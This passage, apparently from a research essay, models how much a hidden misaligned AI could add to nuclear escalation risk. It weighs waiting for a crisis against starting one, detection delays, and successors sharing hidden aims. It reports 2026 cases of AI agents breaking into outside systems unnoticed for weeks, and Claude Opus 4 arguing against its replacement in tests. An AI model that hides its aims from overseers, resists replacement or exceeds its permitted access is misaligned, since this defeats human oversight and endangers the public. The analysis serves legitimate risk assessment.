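The two studies also gave the models no hidden aim to conceal from their operators. Payne's rules allowed the models to deceive an opponent in a game, and they did so regularly, but this is poor evidence of whether they could deceive their own operators for months without being caught. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial".

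Above all, neither study measured both p1 and p0, so neither can give the difference between them. Measuring both would require human teams to face the same crisis with and without interference. The nearest comparison the two studies cite is a wargame between the United States and China by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted more aggressively than national-security experts. That wargame compared AI decision-makers with human ones, so it did not measure how an AI adviser changes what humans decide. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and they leave whether models' tendencies alter real decisions to future work.

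### AI-made content in real crises

According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Ordering an attack because of a fake image would be a much bigger step than believing it.

To show that a fake video changed the course of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a researcher would have to establish that it reached the officials who made the decisions, that they believed it, and that they would have decided differently without it. The number of people who viewed the video would not be enough to establish any of this. The researcher would also have to rule out the Pahalgam attack as the cause. Fake content might have added to public anger and narrowed the leaders' choices, but that effect would be very hard to separate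 from the effect of the attack itself.

Any danger such content adds belongs mostly in p0, like the accidental errors of new AI tools, because the propagandists who make it are people, not misaligned systems.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers weak evidence about AI in military planning. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and both sides used AI to find and track targets. AI Frontiers notes that nobody has linked AI to the decision to go to war. The case is reassuring about open, supervised use, but it doesn't rule out undetected interference.

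### What can be said about p1 minus p0

Neither set of simulations measures p1 minus p0, and there is little underlying evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to assess empirically even the broader question of how AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Anyone estimating p1 minus p0 must therefore rely on assumptions, and should state them.

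One way is to write the effect as

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0) × q × d − p0 × r

Here q is the chance that the interference gets past every check, and d is the chance that it then causes escalation in a crisis that would otherwise have ended safely. The last term allows for interference that backfires. For example, leaders who discover that their information is corrupt may pause, and r is the chance that this stops an escalation that would otherwise have happened.

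Suppose p0 for nuclear use is 1%, d is 10% and r is 5%. Taking q from the earlier table of checks gives the following results.

| Checks during the crisis | q | p1 | p1 minus p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weakened checks | 2.7% | 1.2% | +0.2 points |
| Six independent checks | 0.07% | 0.96% | −0.04 points |
| Six checks that rely on one source | 30% | 3.9% | +2.9 points |

Changing only the structure of the checks moves the result from slightly below zero to almost a quadrupling of the risk. The result falls below zero only if discovery calms the crisis. If leaders blamed the adversary for the corrupted information, discovery could make the crisis worse, and r would have to be negative.

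Simulated rates cannot replace p1. Payne's 95% and a p0 of 1% describe different decision-makers in different situations, so the difference of 94 percentage points between them does not measure an effect.

Future crises won't settle the question either. A researcher would need about 290 crises with interference and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share that involve fighting. At 0.4 nuclear crises a year, that would take about 1,450 years, and the researcher would also have to know which crises a hidden AI system had interfered in.

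Governments may use more AI when the danger is greater, so comparing crises by how much AI they used would be quicker but misleading. Suppose AI has no effect, and 5% of mild crises and 40% of severe ones escalate. If governments use AI in 10 of 40 mild crises and in 8 of 10 severe ones, about 21% of the crises with AI will escalate, compared with 7% of those without.

Experiments could provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign human teams to simulated crises with either sound or corrupted advice, and compare how often each group escalates. Running about 290 games per group would be expensive but possible. Because the volunteers wouldn't face a real war, the result would still need a large margin of error when applied to real crises.

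Until such experiments exist, an estimator should use a separate range for p1 minus p0 at each level of violence, and each range should include zero. Interference with conventional fighting is more plausible than interference with a nuclear launch, because AI is already used in conventional targeting and the rules on human control are strictest for nuclear weapons. But interference that makes fighting more likely also raises the risk of nuclear use. Suppose 20% of nuclear crises lead to fighting, and nuclear use follows in 4% of those and in 0.25% of the rest, which makes p0 for nuclear use 1%. If interference raises the share that lead to fighting from 20% to 25%, the chance of nuclear use rises to about 1.2%, even though no AI system is involved in the nuclear decision.

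## Waiting for a crisis compared with starting one

A hidden system can interfere in a crisis only if it is still in service when one begins. Since 1949 a new nuclear crisis has begun every two and a half to four years on average, and developers replace most AI models sooner than that. Many systems that waited for a crisis would therefore be retired before one began.

### Which comes first

Suppose crises begin at rate λ and the system loses its chance to act at the exit rate μ, independently of each other. In a short interval of h years, the chance that a crisis begins is about λh and the chance that the system exits is about μh. Most short intervals contain neither event. In the first interval that contains one of them, the chance that it is the crisis is λh/(λh + μh). The h cancels, which leaves

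chance that a crisis comes first = λ/(λ + μ)

If crises arise at a rate of λ = 0.5 a year, a system that lasts one year on average (μ = 1) has a 33% chance of encountering one, and a system that lasts five years on average (μ = 0.2) has a 71% chance. The next table uses the crisis rates from the earlier counts.

| Crises and period | λ | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 5 years |
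|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power, 1992–2026, low | 0.03 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Great-power, 1992–2026, high | 0.14 | 7% | 12% | 22% | 41% |
| Great-power, Cold War | 0.37 | 16% | 27% | 43% | 65% |
| Nuclear, 1949–2026, low | 0.27 | 12% | 21% | 35% | 57% |
| Nuclear, 1949–2026, high | 0.40 | 17% | 29% | 44% | 67% |

According to the table, a system that lasts one year on average has a 29% chance of meeting a crisis that comes once in two and a half years on average. This can happen even though the system's average lifetime is shorter than the average wait, because some crises come early and some systems last longer than average.

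The formula assumes a constant exit rate, so some systems leave almost at once and a few last for many years. If every system lasted exactly L years, the chance would be 1 − exp(−λL), as in the Poisson model. With λ = 0.5, this raises the chance from 33% to 39% for one year and from 71% to 92% for five years. Scheduled retirement is closer to a fixed lifetime, while detection could come at any time.

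A crisis may already be under way when the system enters service. If f is the share of time spent in crisis, the chance of meeting a crisis becomes f + (1 − f) × λ/(λ + μ). With λ = 0.40, a lifetime of one year and crises of 60 days, f is about 6% and the chance rises from 29% to 33%. The increase is much larger if the war in Ukraine counts as a single nuclear crisis that has not ended. A system in service today would then already be in a crisis and would not need to wait, although a long, slow crisis may offer it less opportunity than a short one.

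Exit rates for separate causes add up. If replacement removes 0.8 systems a year, detection 0.5 and loss of access 0.2, μ is 1.5 and the average system lasts eight months. Counting only the largest cause will overstate how long systems last.

### How long models stay in service

Replacement is the easiest cause to measure because developers publish retirement dates, though these can depend on where people use the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 2026). It was due to leave ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on 14 October but stay in the API, which lets other companies' software use the model (Business Today, *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*).

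The start dates below mostly come from the models' version names, which can differ from the release date by a few days.

| Model | Where | From | To | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT and Codex | April 2026 | October 2026 | Under 6 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI's API | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 17 months |
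| o3 | OpenAI's API | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's API | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |

The two ChatGPT rows imply an exit rate of two to three a year, and the API rows imply 0.4 to 0.9. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed in the API, where it will last four times as long. Using only the ChatGPT date would overstate the model's exit rate by a factor of four.

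As of mid-November, OpenAI had not scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from the API. The company promises at least six months' notice before removing generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster removal, so GPT-5.5 should remain in the API until at least May 2027, about 13 months after its release. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI can remove preview models with two weeks' notice.

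Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is the better source for calculating a rate, because it covers every recent Claude model. Of the seven with a 2025 date in their names, Anthropic had retired five by early December 2026, after an average of 12.8 months. Dividing those five retirements by the seven models' combined 7.6 years of service gives a μ of 0.66. Calculating μ from the 12.8-month average instead gives 0.94, which is too high because it leaves out the two models still in service.

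A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has committed to preserving model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. A stored model can't act, so retirement counts as an exit. If the developer later brings the model back, its time in service resumes.

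Published retirement schedules do not cover every system. Experimental models inside a company have no public retirement date, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are freely available. Armed forces that test software strictly might keep one approved version for years. Such an installation would have a low μ and is also the kind most likely to be near a military decision.

A model that serves for a year handles many separate tasks and usually starts each without any memory of the others. To wait for a crisis, it would therefore need a fixed tendency to behave differently once it saw evidence of one. Waiting this way is less demanding than it sounds, because no copy has to remember a plan. But developers can test many copies, and any one of them might reveal the tendency.

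### How long unauthorised actions went unnoticed

Detection is the second main cause of exit. In 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered outside computer systems without permission during training or testing. The delays before anyone noticed are the best available evidence of how closely developers watch their models.

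The most fully documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company emailed the government on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff saw the email the next day.

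Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September.

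| Case | Action | Developer knew | Affected organisation told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude, earliest incident | April | 24 July, after 12 to 16 weeks | 27 July | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | Late July, after 7 to 13 weeks | Date not given | 18 September |

The exit rate depends on when the developer finds out, because the developer can withdraw or retrain a system as soon as it knows, even if it tells no one else. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew within 54 days, but the public did not know until 97 days had passed. Using the later date would make detection look about half as fast as it was. Anthropic published six days after discovery, so the choice of date hardly matters in that case.

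Disclosure affects which cases an estimator can find. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it did not need to announce the Gemini breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. It confirmed them only after a newspaper reported them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

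There are several reasons not to treat the 54 days as a detection rate for a patient system. One detection every 54 days is nearly seven a year, which would cut a system's chance of meeting a nuclear crisis before being detected to 6%, even at the high rate of 0.40 crises a year.

The average delay covers only incidents that somebody found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If a case from that month came to light in October 2026, its delay would be 11 months.

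The detections were also linked, because both OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The length of each delay therefore depended partly on how long before July the incident had happened. Without the Hugging Face case, some of these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The affected organisations provided little help with detection. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, and the Australian government is examining why its systems missed the one at Medicare.

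Most importantly, these agents had done something that left a record. A system waiting for a crisis would behave acceptably in the meantime, so a search for unauthorised actions would find nothing. Developers would have to discover its aims another way, such as by testing it in a simulated crisis. They would therefore probably take longer to detect a waiting system than these cases suggest.

The OpenAI model was trying to answer a research question, and the Claude models were trying to win an exercise. The agents were not waiting for anything. Anthropic found no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". Google says Gemini mistook the real sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. These incidents show that developers can overlook serious misconduct for months, but they are not evidence that any system has hidden aims.

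A system may also remain in use after its action is detected. Anthropic still listed two of the Claude models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, as active in December 2026. The company saw the incidents mainly as a failure of its test arrangements, which it changed. If a developer mistook a patient system's first hostile act for a similar accident, the system might get another chance to act.

Detection can also become faster. After OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring, it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Faster detection matters more once a crisis has begun. The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan lasted 18 days. If an AI system had acted on the first day, a developer that took 54 days to notice would have found out five weeks after the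 ceasefire. A developer that took 48 hours could have warned both governments before the first Indian strike.

With so little evidence on detection, the exit rate needs a wide range. A μ of 0.5 suits a model that stays in an API for two years without anyone discovering its aims. A μ of 3 suits a model in a consumer product that the developer updates every few months. A μ of 1 is a reasonable middle value that mostly reflects replacement, with some allowance for detection. At the long-run crisis rates, a system has an 8% to 44% chance of meeting a new nuclear crisis, with a middle estimate of about 25%.

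### Whether successors would share the same aims

We have assumed so far that replacing a model ends its wait for a crisis. If the new model had the same hidden aims, it would wait instead, and the opportunity would remain.

Let s be the chance that a successor shares the aims that matter. Replacement then ends the wait in only a fraction 1 − s of cases, so the effective exit rate is the rate for all other causes plus (1 − s) times the replacement rate. The table assumes rates of 0.9 a year for replacement and 0.1 a year for all other causes, with λ = 0.40.

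| Chance that a successor shares the aims | Effective exit rate | Average wait before exit | Chance of meeting a nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 year | 29% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 years | 42% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 5.3 years | 68% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10 years | 80% |

There is almost no direct evidence for s. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It preferred ethical means but turned to worrying behaviour when the test left it no ethical options. At most, this suggests that a model can respond differently depending on whether its successor shares its values. The tests don't show how often successors do, and a model's reaction to an invented story is weak evidence of stable aims.

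An estimate of s therefore has to be based on how hidden aims would arise. If they arose by accident in one training run, a later run would probably not repeat them, and s would be low. Christiano argues that training produces influence-seeking because seeking influence helps a system perform well. The same pressure would act on every successor, so s could be high even if developers built each model from scratch. Two such models might each seek influence only for themselves, without aiming to cooperate, but this would not change the length of the wait as long as each would have a reason to interfere in a crisis.

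Shared aims also carry a risk for the systems, because a developer that discovers the problem in one model will look for it in the others. A single detection can therefore end the whole line of models. Over ten years of repeated testing, the figure of 0.1 for other causes would probably be too low, which affects the bottom row of the table.

### Comparing the two routes

A system that does not wait has to start a crisis itself. Let W = λ/(λ + μ) be the chance that a crisis comes first, and let c be the chance that the system could start one undetected. If interference is equally likely to succeed whether the system waited for the crisis or started it, waiting is more likely to succeed whenever W is greater than c.

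With λ = 0.40 and μ = 1, W is 29%, so starting a crisis would be better than waiting only if its chance of working, c, were above 29%. c is probably far lower, because a false report would have to get past many people and checks to cause a confrontation in peacetime. For great-power crises at the rates since 1992, W is only 3% to 12%, so the case for waiting is much weaker, although it still holds if c is below 1%.

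This comparison depends on interference being equally likely to succeed whether the system starts a crisis or waits for one, and there are reasons to doubt that. A system that started a crisis could in principle choose the opponents and the moment, whereas one that waited would have to take whatever crisis arose. On the other hand, a crisis built on false information could collapse once someone exposed the falsehood. In a natural crisis, the real dispute would remain after leaders had corrected a false report.

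The comparison also ignores what would have happened anyway. Interference in a natural crisis adds only p1 − p0, while the whole chance of escalation counts as added risk if the system started the crisis. If that chance is also p1, waiting adds more risk only when

W × (p1 − p0) > c × p1

The last column of the table below gives the value of c above which starting a crisis would add more risk than waiting, when W is 29%. The table uses the same illustrative probabilities as before.

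| Outcome | p0 | p1 | Starting adds more if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, small effect of interference | 1% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Nuclear use, large effect | 1% | 3.9% | 21% |
| Fighting between the opponents | 20% | 25% | 6% |

When interference has only a small effect, the threshold falls from 29% to about 5%. Simply comparing W with c shows which route is more likely to end in a war while the system is in service, whatever the war's cause, but not how much danger the system adds. If c is around 1%, waiting ranks higher on both measures, but if c is 10%, the two measures can rank the routes differently.

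A system could also combine the two approaches, waiting for a crisis during most of its time in service and trying to start one only if it expected to be replaced soon. Adding the chance that a crisis arises on its own to the chance that the system succeeds in starting one would overstate the total, because the system would try to start one only if none had already arisen.

### The added risk per year

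The chance of meeting a crisis describes a single system. Someone estimating the danger to the world needs a yearly figure instead. If λ crises begin each year, a suitable system is present and able to act in a fraction a of them, and its interference raises the chance of escalation by p1 − p0, then

added risk per year = λ × a × (p1 − p0)

The exit rate μ affects the result through a, the share of time that a misaligned system is in a relevant position. If a system takes up such a position e times a year, counting only the periods when none is there, and loses it at rate μ, then a = e/(e + μ). If one arrives after nine years on average and stays for one year, a is 10%. If it stays for five years, a is about 36%. Multiplying the result by λ/(λ + μ) as well would count the exits twice.

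The system must be able to influence something that matters to the crisis, as well as being present. The OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal had reached a foreign government's computers, but the information there was about health statistics. An estimate of *a* should include the chance that a system has access to analysis or communications that leaders rely on, and that it recognises that a crisis is happening.

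In the next table, the values of a and the effects of interference are assumptions. The rates are the long-run rates for nuclear crises.

| Illustrative case | λ | a | Added chance of nuclear use per crisis | Added nuclear use per year | Added chance of fighting per crisis | Added fighting per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.27 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 10% | 0.2 points | 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000 | 5 points | 0.17%, or 1 in 600 |
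| High | 0.40 | 50% | 2.9 points | 0.58%, or 1 in 170 | 10 points | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

The low case is zero because interference may have no effect, and then it doesn't matter how often crises occur or how many systems are waiting. The high case multiplies three high values, so it is less likely than any one of them alone.

With a p0 of 1%, the risk of nuclear use without AI is 0.33% a year in the middle case, and interference raises it by about a fiftieth. In the high case, the risk without AI is 0.40% a year, and interference more than doubles it. The relative increase is a × (p1 − p0)/p0, which does not depend on the crisis rate λ. Whether the world has entered a period of more frequent crises therefore does not affect how large a share of the risk comes from AI interference.

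The high case can also make up most of a weighted average. With weights of 45% each on the low and middle cases and 10% on the high case, the added risk of nuclear use would be about 0.06% a year, and 95% of that would come from the high case. Checking whether the high case's values of a and p1 are realistic would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of crises.

Shared aims among successors make a given system's wait effectively longer, but they don't have to raise a in this formula. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of having hidden aims. If the chances are independent, the dangerous models are scattered through time. If successors always share their predecessor's aims, there is a 1% chance of a very long dangerous period and a 99% chance of none. The share of time at risk averages 1% in both cases.

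When several models are in service at once, shared aims can even lower a. Anthropic alone had 16 active models in early December 2026. If each has a 1% chance of having hidden aims, the chance that at least one does is 15% when the models are independent and 1% when they all share the same aims.

### Objections and replies

Even if crises are common, a sceptic could object that waiting for one solves only the easier part of the problem, because the AI system must still change how the crisis goes.

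Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of starting a crisis (c) and a 29% chance that one arises while it waits (W), and that its interference changes the outcome of one crisis in 500 (p1 − p0). Waiting is then 29 times as likely to succeed as starting a crisis, but its chance of success is still only about 1 in 1,700. People who cite the frequency of crises as evidence of serious danger are therefore also assuming a high p1 − p0, which they need to defend separately.

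The sceptic can also point out that few past nuclear crises led to open fighting between nuclear-armed opponents, and none to nuclear use. Leaders coped with false alarms, accidents or misread signals in several of those crises, so one more false report might make little difference.

A low p0 does not show that interference would fail, because the record contains no crises in which a hidden AI system is known to have interfered. Past errors were also accidental. Some made the other side look more dangerous than it was and others less, while a misaligned system could produce errors that all pointed the same way. But the record is evidence of how leaders respond to alarming news. If they usually look for a way out even then, false news will also tend to have less effect, which supports a low value for p1 − p0, though not zero.

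The crises worth waiting for are also rare. Most nuclear crises seem to carry little risk, and a few carry most of it. The first crisis a system met would probably be mild, so acting in it might reveal the system for nothing. If the system held out for the most dangerous one in 20, the arrival rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.02, and a system that lasted a year would have a 2% chance of seeing such a crisis. If it held out for the worst one in four, the chance would be 9%. The table of waiting chances and the highest estimates of p1 therefore describe different crises, and multiplying them overstates the risk. A defender of the argument could point to long-lived military installations or to successors with shared aims. An exit rate of 0.1 would raise the chance of meeting a one-in-20 crisis from 2% to 17%.

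A system waiting for a crisis would also have to recognise a real one, and the incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on whether it could. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its actions would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. According to Anthropic, it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A model that made this mistake in a crisis would miss its opportunity. If it instead mistook a simulated crisis for a real one and acted, it would reveal its misalignment to its developers.

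Both kinds of mistake can be included in the formula. Suppose λ is 0.40 and μ is 1, but the system recognises only half of real crises. Its effective arrival rate is then 0.20, and its chance of acting in a crisis falls from 29% to 17%. If developers also test it with 100 simulated crises a year and it mistakes one in 100 of them for a real crisis, detection adds 1 to the exit rate μ and the chance falls further, to 9%. More capable models may become better at telling tests from reality, which would reverse both effects. The newest of the three Claude models realised that its target was real and stopped its attack, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.
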